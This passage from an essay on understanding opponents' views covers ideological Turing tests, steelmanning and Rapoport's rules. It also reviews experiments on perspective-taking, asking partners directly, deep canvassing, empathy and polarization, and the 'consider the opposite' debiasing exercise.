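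Caplan expected to win because every economics student at Princeton had to learn Keynesian arguments, and none had to learn libertarian ones. That advantage comes more from exposure than from open-mindedness. One of his readers, an American Jew, said that people in a minority generally learn the majority's views because they are surrounded by them, so he could pass as a Christian far more easily than his Christian friends could pass as Jews. Passing the test is therefore evidence that someone understands a view, but not that they made a special effort to understand it or that their own side is more reasonable.

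The law professor Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, tried writing as a liberal on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he pointed out that they already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. The test only works if the judges don't know which writers actually hold the view they are presenting.

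### Libresco's trials

Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion, organized a better trial the same year. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen people, some atheists and some Christians, answered four questions as atheists and four as Christians. Readers then voted on which answers were sincere.

Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* gives the results for the Christian answers, which 93 Christians judged. Libresco herself convinced 78% of them, more than any real Christian did, while one real Christian convinced only 30%. The judges could tell Christians from atheists, but not very well, as the eight Christians convinced about 59% of them on average and the six atheists about 49%. The remaining participant claimed to be both.

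Another 85 judges were atheists, and they apparently could not tell real Christians from imitators. They found the real Christians convincing 53% of the time and the imitators 55% of the time. An atheist therefore learns little about whether they understand Christianity by convincing other atheists. Libresco chose the winners using only the votes of people who held the view being imitated.

But people who hold a view can also be misled. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco recalls that one Catholic did very well posing as an atheist because many atheists assumed no Christian would enjoy a certain webcomic. She also blames her first set of questions, which were so dull that anyone could guess the expected answers. When she asked stranger questions the next year, the answers varied more, and some atheists accused one another of being fakes.

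Specialist knowledge can be just as misleading. According to Patheos' *Sophisters, Economists, and Calculators Succeed on the Last ITT Question*, a Christian in a later round convinced 67% of non-Christian judges with a technical answer about whether markets could provide government services. The answer sounded as if it came from a real person with a real interest, but it is very weak evidence of how well its author understood unbelief.

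Caplan used a more relevant clue when he voted in the first trial. In Econlib's *Judge the Religious Turing Test*, he says he became suspicious of supposed atheists who dwelt on the problem of evil, the question of why a good God would allow suffering. He thought this argument troubles Christians deeply but that atheists seldom make much of it. If he was right, the imitators had brought their own questions to the view they were imitating, the same mistake Kuhn made when he first read Aristotle.

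The format also affects how people who hold the view write about it. A reader of Libresco's account noted that a liberal Christian had answered honestly but done badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. If real Christians respond by writing what a typical Christian would say, imitators need only copy a stereotype. Libresco asked people to answer honestly as themselves, but the reader replied that people can do so and still have a lot of choice about what to say. An atheist who hates medieval theology and loves C. S. Lewis can truthfully mention either.

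### Steelmanning and Rapoport's rules

A steelman would fail an ideological Turing test if opponents didn't recognize it as their own argument. For example, an engineer might defend Bill's habit of turning his thermostat up high by pointing out that this keeps the furnace running until the bedrooms at the far end of the house are warm. The argument is good and may even give Bill a reason to carry on, but he has never thought of it, and it relies entirely on the engineer's theory of the thermostat.

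One of Caplan's readers complained about people who quietly replace the premises of an opponent's argument with their own, then mock the nonsense that results. Someone who steelmans an argument can make the same replacement without the mockery, by keeping the conclusion but defending it with premises they already find plausible.

A person can fail an ideological Turing test by arguing for a view better than its holders do. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *The Ideological Turing Test*, an atheist hoped to write a case for Christianity that atheists would find at least superficially compelling. Another member warned that arguments radically better than the ones most Christians give would sound out of place to Christian judges. Steelmanning, or making the strongest case for a view, is still worth doing for someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true, since it doesn't matter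 then who thought of the best argument for it. But it is a poor guide to what the people who hold the view think.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a procedure that avoids some of this problem. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he credits it to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticizing someone, a person should:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they say they wish they had put it that way themselves.
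2. List the points on which the two of them agree, especially any that most people would not accept.
3. Mention anything they have learned from the other person.
4. Only then say a word of rebuttal or criticism.

The restatement may improve on the original, as a steelman does, but the opponent decides whether it is still their position. The engineer's defense of Bill would probably fail this test, because Bill could say it wasn't what he meant. In an ideological Turing test, the imitator gets no such reply and no second attempt. But an opponent who knows who is speaking may approve a restatement out of politeness, which anonymous judges have no reason to do.

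### Three reasons for each side

Brand and colleagues turned Caplan's idea into a much larger experiment. They recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of the British disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person imagined chatting with someone on their own side and wrote three reasons that person might give, then did the same for someone on the other side. This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic, half of them imitations.

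Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each dispute, rated 60 arguments each without knowing who had written them. They rated how strongly they agreed with each argument, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side.

Brand and colleagues had decided in advance on two criteria for passing:

- **Absolute:** an imitation passes if a person who really holds the view marks it 6 ("agree") or 7.
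- **Relative:** an imitation passes if its rating is at least as high as the average that holders gave to genuine arguments from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole point.

The table gives the ratings by people who really held the view, and how often the imitations passed.

| Imitators | Average rating, genuine arguments | Average rating, imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
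|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans posing as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans posing as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters posing as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents posing as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers posing as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers posing as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

About 71% of the imitations met the relative criterion for veganism, 54% for vaccines and 65% for Brexit, and neither side of any dispute did clearly better. Brand and colleagues conclude that opponents understand each other rather well, but leave open whether the figures are surprisingly high or low.

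The two criteria disagree most about the vegans. Non-vegans were lukewarm about arguments of every kind, including genuine ones from their own side, which they rated 4.49 on average. That rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree," so under the relative criterion a vegan's imitation could pass with a 4, while an imitation of a vegan needed a 6. The relative criterion is fairer than the absolute one, because vegans should not fail just because non-vegans are lukewarm about every argument. But it sets very different standards for different groups, and if the non-vegans' average had been 0.01 higher, the vegans would have needed a 5.

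The pass rates would be easier to interpret if we knew how many genuine arguments met the same standard. Many must have fallen short, since the standard was close to the average rating for genuine arguments. The average ratings are more informative. Imitations scored lower than genuine arguments in all six groups, by less than 0.2 points for veganism, about a quarter of a point for Brexit, and 0.6 to 0.75 points for vaccines.

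### Do people who pass think better of their opponents?

Before writing anything, people in the veganism and Brexit groups rated how much they agreed that their opponents were ignorant, were immoral, or had good reasons. (The vaccine arguments came from an earlier study that didn't include these questions.) People whose imitations passed had judged their opponents less harshly.

For Brexit, the difference was small. Among people whose imitations failed, 38% rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 41% among those whose imitations passed. For veganism, the size of the difference depended on the criterion. The share who rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral rose from 44% to 70% under the absolute criterion, but only from 56% to 58% under the relative one.

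The large difference probably came from comparing non-vegans with vegans. Under the absolute criterion, non-vegans wrote about 69% of the imitations that passed, and vegans wrote about 70% of those that failed. If vegans are more inclined to think their opponents immoral, as one might expect of people who object to killing animals for food, the difference would appear even if understanding were unrelated to these judgments. The remaining association is weak. People who understand their opponents may judge them more kindly as a result, or people who already think kindly of their opponents may try harder to imagine their reasons.

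Brand and colleagues also predicted that people would do better if they often read about the topic or discussed it with people who disagreed, but they found no sign of this. For veganism, people who did more of either were less likely to pass the absolute criterion, perhaps because most of them were vegans. The amount of time people report may also matter less than what they read, whom they talk to, and whether they listen mainly for mistakes.

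### What passing leaves out

Writing three reasons is much easier than answering questions for an hour in Caplan's chat room. Someone might write "I don't want animals to suffer" without knowing what vegans think about eggs from a neighbor's well-kept hens. A framework connects its reasons to one another and to new cases, and this test doesn't measure whether someone understands those connections. The task is still a reasonable way to find out whether people know the reasons their opponents commonly give, which is what Brand and colleagues wanted to learn.

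Agreement is also an imperfect sign that an imitation is good. Non-vegans rated arguments for veganism 4.55 on average, slightly higher than arguments against it, so a person posing as a non-vegan could have submitted vegan arguments and done about as well. In Caplan's test, judges decide whether the writer is one of them, which is closer to what we want to know. Libresco's results show how often they get it wrong, though.

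The researchers removed sarcasm and insults from many of the imitations so that raters could not guess the writer's side, and they rewrote everything in the first person. One person had described vaccine opponents as idiots who expect to become magnetic, and the edited version said only that the writer expected to become magnetic. This editing makes sense for a test of whether people know what their opponents say, but it hides some of the best evidence that a writer cannot see how a sensible person could hold the view.

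Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that people on opposite sides have some notion of each other's reasons. There were many raters, they didn't know who had written what, and most imitations did nearly as well as the genuine ones.

### Studies that found misperception

Earlier studies were less encouraging. Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) studied students who were hawks or doves about the Vietnam War. According to a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley, quoted in Econlib's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, the students wrote statements that they thought a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements meant for their own side.

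Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves, but only 11 of the 40 written by hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by doves. The doves therefore exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while the hawks hardly exaggerated the doves' views. Dawes and colleagues suggested that moderate opinions may be harder to take in and remember, or that people exaggerate an opponent's position because doing so makes the opponent's arguments easier to dismiss.

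The same numbers also allow a more optimistic reading. If we count only rejections for being too extreme, hawks accepted 60% of the doves' imitations and 73% of statements by fellow hawks. Doves accepted 78% of the hawks' imitations and 80% of statements by fellow doves. These results look a lot like what Brand and colleagues found half a century later. Dawes and colleagues looked for exaggeration and found some, while Brand and colleagues asked how often imitations were good enough.

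Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, borrowed the idea of asking people to answer as a typical member of each side, but used a questionnaire. Their 2,212 American participants rated how much five moral concerns matter, answering variously as themselves, as a typical liberal and as a typical conservative. Preventing harm and being fair are mainly about individuals, while loyalty, respect for authority and purity are more about groups and traditions.

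People correctly expected liberals to care more about harm and fairness and conservatives to care more about the rest, but they greatly exaggerated the differences. On all ten measures, they predicted a larger gap between typical liberals and conservatives than actually existed between the most extreme liberals and conservatives in the sample.

For example, when people rated how relevant harm is to deciding what is right or wrong, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57 points on a six-point scale. Participants as a whole predicted a gap of 1.31. Liberals predicted 1.78, while conservatives predicted 0.58, which was almost exactly right. But conservatives predicted a gap of 1.53 on the relevance of purity, when the real gap was 0.69. Liberals were the least accurate overall, though the volunteers on the research website may not have been typical of either side.

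People also exaggerated the views of their own side. Liberals thought typical liberals care even more about harm and fairness than they really do, and conservatives thought typical conservatives care less about them than they really do. This may help explain why Christian judges rejected the sincere answers of a real Christian. It also means that people make some of the same errors about their own side as they do about their opponents.

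Graham's and Brand's results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A liberal may know that conservatives value respect for authority and write an acceptable reason that mentions it, while thinking that conservatives value it twice as much as they do. The mistake goes unnoticed because a written reason doesn't have to state how much weight it carries. A questionnaire measures only that weight, so someone who knows every argument on the other side can still make large errors. People seem to know what their opponents say much better than how strongly or how uniformly they believe it.

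The wording probably contributes too. Asking people to answer as a "typical conservative" may make them think of a party stereotype, which is partly why Graham and colleagues included extreme partisans in the comparison. Brand and colleagues asked only what reasons someone might give, which is easier to get right because almost any common reason will do.

### Understanding why the goal looks good

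The philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), wants people to understand each other empathetically, which means grasping what an action means from the point of view of the person doing it. One way to do this is to imagine having that person's beliefs and desires while setting aside one's own. If you want bread and believe that Waitrose is the best place nearby to buy it, I can see why it's sensible for you to go there. Neither a list of reasons nor a questionnaire captures this kind of understanding very well.

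Hannon's political example is Harris, a man who voted for Donald Trump. To understand him, other people have to know what he hoped the vote would achieve and recognize how that was good from his point of view. They can do this and still think he was wrong. Hannon believes such understanding has value even if nobody's beliefs become more accurate, because people who see their opponents as stupid or wicked can't work with them.

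Hannon recommends Caplan's test, which he calls the political Turing test, as a useful but imperfect check. A Democrat who says that people voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail. Hannon would accept a neutral judge, although Libresco's atheist judges are a reason to prefer judges who hold the view. The test also can't fully show whether someone sees what is attractive in a view. A good actor may pass by learning the right phrases without seeing anything attractive in them, while a person with real sympathy for Harris may fail because they write clumsily.

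Hannon also warns that failing to make sense of a view can mislead people. The philosopher Olivia Bailey points out that people who can't imagine having an attitude tend to conclude that it makes no sense, when their own imagination may be at fault. Succeeding is also risky, because it is hard to keep empathizing with someone's outlook without coming to feel that it is partly right. Hannon is therefore wary of trying to empathize with terrorists.

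### A harder test

Predicting how a view's holders would respond to new evidence is harder to fake than listing their usual reasons, but none of these tests requires it. Graham and colleagues already compare predictions with real answers, and the same method could work here.

The researchers would choose a set of new findings or cases, some welcome to the view's holders and some not. Outsiders would predict how far each one will change the holders' average belief. The holders would then see the findings, while a randomly chosen comparison group sees something else. A simple score would be

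score = 1 − (outsider's average squared error) / (average squared error of predicting no change)

Perfect predictions score 1. Predictions that are only as accurate as assuming nobody ever changes their mind score 0, and less accurate ones score below 0.

Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment illustrates how such a test might turn out. On their seven-point scale, a report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by about 0.36 points, and a report in favor raised it by about 0.12. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty thinks that supporters always respond to opposing evidence by believing more strongly, and predicts a rise of 0.3 after the unwelcome report and 0.5 after the welcome one. This opponent would score about −3. Another opponent, who predicts a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.2, would score about 0.8. Both might have written equally good reasons for supporting the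 death penalty. A real test would need many more than two findings, and because the changes are so small, measuring them accurately would require many people who hold the view.

We should also compare an outsider's score with the scores of people who hold the view, since they may exaggerate when predicting how others on their side will respond, as Graham's participants did. We can't reasonably expect an outsider to predict better than they do.

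Someone could still do well by knowing a lot about surveys and nothing about the framework. To make this harder, outsiders could also predict how holders will explain something, and the holders could say whether they would use that explanation. For example, we could tell an engineer that Bill's house took just as long to warm up at a high setting as at a moderate one, and ask what Bill will say. An engineer who predicts that Bill will be puzzled and check whether someone has left a window open probably understands him, while one who expects him simply to deny it does not.

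## Does imagining yourself in the other person's place help you understand them?

People who misjudge their opponents are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Psychologists call this perspective-taking: imagining another person's point of view from what one already knows. It might give someone more accurate beliefs about the other person, warmer feelings toward them, or more openness to their opinions. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, an engineer could grow fond of Bill without learning how he thinks a thermostat works, or learn exactly what he thinks and still be sure he is wrong.

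### Imagination and accuracy

In *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936), Dale Carnegie promised that seeing things from other people's point of view would work wonders. Most people still expect it to help. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 online workers descriptions of various tests of how well people understand others, and asked whether telling test-takers to take the other person's perspective would improve their scores. About 68% expected higher scores, 16% expected lower scores, and 16% expected no difference.

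The researchers' 25 experiments did not support the majority's prediction. In the first 15, people looked at pictures or short videos of strangers and judged, for example, which emotion a face or posture expressed, whether a smile was genuine, or whether a speaker was lying. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told to imagine being the person they saw. The second group reported trying harder to see things from the other person's perspective, took longer, and got slightly fewer answers right.

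A photograph provides little information for imagining a stranger's perspective, so the next nine experiments mostly involved people who knew something about each other. Couples, and strangers who had just talked briefly, predicted each other's opinions or taste in films, jokes, art or leisure activities. Perspective-taking didn't make their predictions more accurate either.

Eyal and colleagues combined all 25 experiments using a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

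d = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation

The instruction lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32), where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people without the instruction did better than the average person who had it, compared with 50% if the instruction made no difference. The researchers could not explain the drop. They wondered whether people were thinking too hard, but telling another group to think hard did not lower its scores. Because the drop was small and varied between experiments, it is safer to conclude only that the instruction doesn't improve accuracy.

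This does not mean people should stop thinking about what others want. Participants who weren't given the instruction also had to guess what was in someone else's mind, so they were already thinking about that person. A politician who drafts a law without considering the people it affects might do better after a reminder. But the reminder would only prompt the politician to use existing beliefs about those people, some of which could be wrong.

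Kuhn's experience with Aristotle is consistent with these results. His breakthrough came while he was gazing out of a window, but he had been reading the *Physics*, so he had Aristotle's own words to work with and could go back to them afterward.

### Less egocentric but no more accurate

Perspective-taking did reduce egocentric error, the tendency to treat other people as if they shared one's own knowledge or opinions. Eyal and colleagues measured this error with a story in which a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of four containers. They knew the violin was in the red one, but Vicki did not, so a high estimate for red suggests they had confused her knowledge with their own.

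In one experiment, people told to take another person's perspective gave the red container a 28% chance on average, a less egocentric estimate than the 39% given by people without that instruction. In the same session, the perspective-takers were less accurate at judging emotions from 24 photographs of faces, averaging 17.4 correct answers against 18.9 for the others.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a person predicts someone else's opinion by averaging their own opinion with whatever else they believe about the other person:

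prediction = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × other guess

Here w is the weight the person gives to their own opinion, and a less egocentric person has a lower w. Suppose Tom rates bowling 6 on a seven-point scale and has a vague idea that women don't enjoy it, which suggests that his wife would rate it 2. He predicts 5.2 if w is 0.8, and 3.6 if he becomes less egocentric and w falls to 0.4. That change increases his error from 0.2 to 1.4 if her real rating is 5, but reduces it from 3.2 to 1.6 if her real rating is 2. Relying less on his own opinion helps only if what he relies on instead is a better guide to hers.

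For couples, assuming that the other person shares your views may not make you less accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own. In several of Eyal and colleagues' own experiments, people told to assume that the other person saw everything as they did became much more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

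Experiments can easily hide this problem. If researchers study only topics on which Republicans and Democrats are known to disagree, anyone who moves their prediction away from their own opinion becomes more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about the other party. Eyal and colleagues compare this to curing someone's habit of calling tails when the coin has two heads.

Becoming less egocentric may help people with rival frameworks less than their disagreement suggests, because they usually already know that they disagree about the main claim. The liberals and conservatives whom Graham and colleagues studied greatly exaggerated how far apart their values were. Someone who makes that mistake is already moving too far from their own view when they predict the other side's, and trying harder to imagine a very different person could make the mistake worse.

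### Asking

The final experiment by Eyal and colleagues compared perspective-taking with perspective-getting, which means learning another person's point of view by asking them and listening. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

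The researchers randomly assigned the predictors to five groups. One group could use any strategy. Another spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. The other three spent about five minutes asking their partner about the statements. One of these groups had the full list of statements, and the other two each had a different half. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to turn the answers into numbers.

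| | Any strategy | Imagined partner's day | Asked about half (two groups) | Asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of predictions with real answers | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Exactly right, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Thought they had exactly right | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.5 and 13.5 | 14.8 |

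People who asked about every statement made much smaller errors than people who could use any strategy. Those who imagined their partner's day made larger errors than the people who could use any strategy, although the difference on the other two measures of accuracy could be due to chance. Random guessing would have produced about three exact answers, so these couples had learned less about each other in ten years together than they thought.

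Unsurprisingly, people predict answers better after hearing them, but they didn't seem to notice the advantage. Every group rated its confidence at about 7 out of 10, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Someone who has only imagined an opponent's view may therefore feel just as sure of it as someone who has asked.

Asking about half of the statements did not help people predict the other half. Hoch had chosen largely unrelated statements, so a partner's opinion on one was a poor guide to the others. The parts of a framework are related, so a few good questions might reveal much more about it, but this experiment could not test that. Its exact figures are also uncertain because each group had only about 20 couples.

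The conversations may also have changed some people's minds. Predictors who asked about everything ended up with opinions closer to their partner's than predictors who could use any strategy. This effect is separate from accuracy, and it is a risk for anyone who wants to understand a view without adopting it.

### Why people don't ask

Asking works well, but people may not do it even when they can. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three studies at Tilburg University that tested this. In the first, 46 participants predicted how happy another person would be with various ways of splitting money between the two of them. They could message that person, secretly an assistant of the researchers, at any time in a chat window open beside the questions. Only 12 asked anything relevant.

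Asking didn't make those 12 more accurate. The participants were also imagining how they would feel about each split, and most people share the same reactions to receiving more or less money, so their own reactions were probably a good enough guide. In the other two studies, people predicted what someone else thought products cost, or that person's attitudes on a wide range of topics. Those who asked predicted more accurately. In the attitudes study, 70% asked something, but only 12.5% asked thoroughly.

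Confidence was one obstacle to asking, because people who were sure of their predictions had less reason to check them. Telling participants that asking was the best strategy did not make them ask more. Even people whose jobs depend on asking may not ask much. The same paper cites research in which doctors interrupted patients after an average of 23 seconds.

### Sharing the other person's situation

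A person can also learn something about another's feelings by going through the same experience. Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, asked people to estimate a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Participants could either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. They were much more accurate when they looked at the pictures, but they overestimated how much they could learn from the face and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing.

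The researchers call looking at the pictures "getting perspective", although nobody asks the stranger anything. Looking at the pictures works because people can use their own reactions to guess someone else's, which is a kind of egocentric judgment. It should therefore work best when people react alike, as they often do to a frightening or disgusting picture.

People with rival frameworks often react differently to the same thing. An engineer who sits in Bill's cold living room will feel as cold as Bill does but won't feel the need to turn the dial up high. When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same study, each group learns what the other has read but not how the other interprets it. Eyal and colleagues similarly warn about sighted people who walk around blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like. Sharing a situation can still correct mistakes about the situation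 itself, such as how dangerous a neighborhood feels at night or how little time a nurse has for each patient.

### Arguing as an opponent would

Perspective-taking may also affect how open people are to a view they reject. Writing an argument for such a view can soften the writer's own opinion. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found across three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people that this effect was weaker when writers first imagined being someone who held the opposing view.

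Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes the first experiment, in which 484 Reddit users rated their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. They expected to debate it with a 22-year-old man from Ohio, actually fictitious, whose politics were the opposite of theirs. Some thought of reasons for the other position, while others first pictured the man's life and feelings and then thought of reasons he might have. Those who only thought of reasons changed their ratings by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for those who also imagined being him.

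Catapano and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 998 other people. The changes were larger in the last experiment, about universal basic income, where people who only thought of reasons changed by 5.5 points and those who imagined an opponent with different politics changed by 1.7. In these experiments, perspective-taking removed most of the benefit of arguing for the opposing view, but it did not push people further from that view.

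In *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire* (Waikar, 2019), Tormala explains the likely reason. A liberal who has to argue against universal health care will look for reasons a liberal could accept. After imagining being a conservative, the same person will produce conservative reasons, which depend on values the liberal doesn't share. For example, the liberal might at first worry that a hostile government could use a public system to restrict abortion, but after imagining being a conservative might object that people should pay their own way. The liberal will probably find the first argument more persuasive. The participants' ratings weakly support this explanation. On a seven-point scale, people who had imagined being the man from Ohio rated their arguments 3.3 for consistency with their own values, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't.

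If a clash of values causes the problem, it should disappear when the imagined opponent shares the person's values. In the last experiment, people who imagined someone with their own general politics but a different view of basic income became more open to that view than people who had only thought of reasons for it. Rucker suggested to Kellogg Insight that this may be because people dislike disagreeing with their own side. If he is right, they became more open partly out of loyalty, which has little to do with understanding the argument.

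An argument that persuades the writer less may still represent the opponent's view more accurately. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, Catapano says that people who took an opponent's perspective did it well and wrote arguments the other side might really use. Like the engineer with Bill, the liberal who worries about abortion defends someone else's conclusion from the liberal's own premises. That argument may change the liberal's mind, but it would probably fail an ideological Turing test, while the argument about paying one's own way might pass.

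An unpersuasive argument is not a sign of understanding. Tormala calls the conservative arguments in his example stereotypical, and real conservatives might not recognize them as their own.

Catapano's remark doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that perspective-taking doesn't improve accuracy, because the tasks were different. Eyal and colleagues asked everyone to predict what another person thought, whereas the Reddit users who didn't imagine an opponent only had to come up with reasons. Imagining a particular opponent may have reminded the others to think about what he would say, which they could have done without knowing any more about him.

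The right person to imagine therefore depends on the purpose. People who want to become more open to universal basic income could imagine someone like themselves who supports it. But that is the wrong person to imagine if they want to know why most supporters favor it.

### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved people who had agreed to take part. Political campaigners have tested a longer-lasting way to change attitudes, often called deep canvassing, on voters who were not expecting them. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people.

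The canvassers asked voters for their opinion on a policy and the considerations they saw on each side, and listened without criticizing the answers. They also told stories from relevant personal experience and asked voters for theirs. Kalla and Broockman thought this would work better than argument because stories are harder to argue with, and because people have less to defend when the listener doesn't judge them.

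In the first experiment, some voters had a conversation about immigration that included the stories and the nonjudgmental listening, and others had the same conversation with only the arguments. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation reduced prejudice and opposition to policies that would help immigrants, and the change lasted at least four months. But the effect was very small (d = 0.08), meaning that about 53% of the voters who had this conversation had more favorable attitudes afterward than the average voter who didn't. In the experiments on attitudes toward transgender people, the effect was 0.08 when canvassers visited and 0.04 when they telephoned.

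Broockman and Kalla (2016) had earlier attributed the effects of similar conversations to a form of perspective-taking. Canvassers in South Florida had asked voters to remember a time when others judged them for being different, hoping the voters would see a parallel with transgender people. The later experiments found that a conversation could work without this step. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then separated several kinds of story that the earlier conversations had combined. They found support for perspective-getting, in this case hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

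Asking and listening therefore seem to improve attitudes as well as accuracy, but these experiments measured only attitudes. A voter who hears one immigrant's story may become more sympathetic to immigrants in general and still have mistaken ideas about why most of them came. The canvassers also wanted to persuade people, and someone who listens to check whether their own views are wrong may ask different questions.

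### Warmth toward opponents

Canvassers hear many stories from voters who disagree with them. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied activists in three real campaigns, two of them about immigration. They argue that trying to persuade people with opposing views can make activists less hostile to the other side, because they get a chance to learn its perspective firsthand.

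Encouraging people to value empathy can also make them sound friendlier. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathizing With the Opposition May Make You More Politically Persuasive*, researchers asked 1,000 people to write to a member of the other American party about gun control. Those who had first read a strong argument that empathy is useful were nearly twice as likely to use conciliatory language, such as "we all want" or "I understand that". Such phrases may help a conversation along, but people can use them without understanding the other side.

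Feeling for other people can even make political hostility worse. Psychologists distinguish perspective-taking from empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. People usually feel more compassion for members of their own group, so a compassionate voter may be especially angry with a party that seems to harm that group. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland found in 2020 that Americans with more empathic concern liked their own party more and the other party less. They were also more willing to stop a speaker who had insulted their own party than one who had insulted the other. But they were more comfortable than other people with a relative marrying someone from the other party.

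In *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization* (2024), Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher repeated the research with a sample of 1,258 voters in the Netherlands. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between people's feelings about their favorite and least favorite parties was about 2 points wider for those with the highest possible score on empathic concern than for otherwise similar people with the lowest. Perspective-taking had no clear effect in the American study, but in the Netherlands it was associated with less polarization on some measures.

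The Dutch researchers also gave 438 students a news story about a protest that stopped a political speech. Students who scored high on perspective-taking treated speakers from the left and the right about equally, while low scorers were more willing to silence the other side's speaker. Empathic concern did not increase this bias, although it had in the United States. The researchers had planned to recruit 900 students, so they may have missed weaker effects.

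These results are about people who say they often take other people's perspectives. Telling someone to do it may have a different effect. Perspective-taking might make people fairer to their opponents, or fair-minded people might be more inclined to try it. The questionnaire also doesn't measure whether people get those perspectives right. A Dutch voter could score high and treat every party's speakers fairly, yet be badly mistaken about why anyone votes for the radical right.

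## Can the skill be trained, and by which exercises?

People who often try to see other points of view but get them wrong might improve with practice, depending on what they practice. Researchers have tested exercises that take a few seconds and courses that take an hour or more. Most studies measured how fairly people treated evidence, how warmly they felt toward opponents, or whether they changed their opinions. Very few checked whether people understood their opponents' views more accurately afterward.

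### Imagining the opposite result

One of the best-supported exercises is to ask yourself whether you would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this by repeating the 1979 death penalty experiment with new instructions. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty again read two invented studies with opposite results. The researchers told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and told another to keep asking themselves the question above. A third group got no extra instructions.

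People who were asked to be fair still preferred the study that supported their own side, but those who imagined the opposite result largely stopped doing so.

This is probably because people who rate studies unfairly already think they are being fair, so they see nothing to change when told to be fair. The question gives them a specific check to make. A death penalty supporter who complains that neighboring states differ in many ways besides their laws has to ask whether this would have seemed so important if the comparison had favored deterrence. If not, they can drop the complaint or apply it to both studies.

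The second experiment was about personality. People who want to find out whether someone is an extravert tend to ask questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as how they would liven up a party. Materials that brought the opposite personality to mind reduced this tendency more than asking people to be fair did. The two experiments had about 150 participants in total.

The technique also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just heard. Car experts who heard a suggested price for a used car were less influenced by it if they first listed arguments against it.

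These experiments measured judgments made on the spot, so they don't show whether people later ask the question unprompted. The 1984 experiment also found less polarization, but that evidence is weaker than the evidence about how participants rated the studies. The polarization result relied on participants' own reports of how far their minds had changed, the measure that had misled researchers in 1979.

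Someone with good grounds for a belief should be careful when asking whether they would judge a source the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion, because the answer may reasonably be no. A person with strong evidence that a drug works is right to trust a website less if it says the drug doesn't work, and more if it says the drug does. The question is more useful for criticisms of a study's method, since a sample of twenty people is equally small whichever way the result comes out.

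The exercise also teaches people little about their opponents. A supporter of the death penalty could learn to rate deterrence studies fairly and never discover that many opponents care much more about the risk of executing an innocent person.

### Galef's thought experiments

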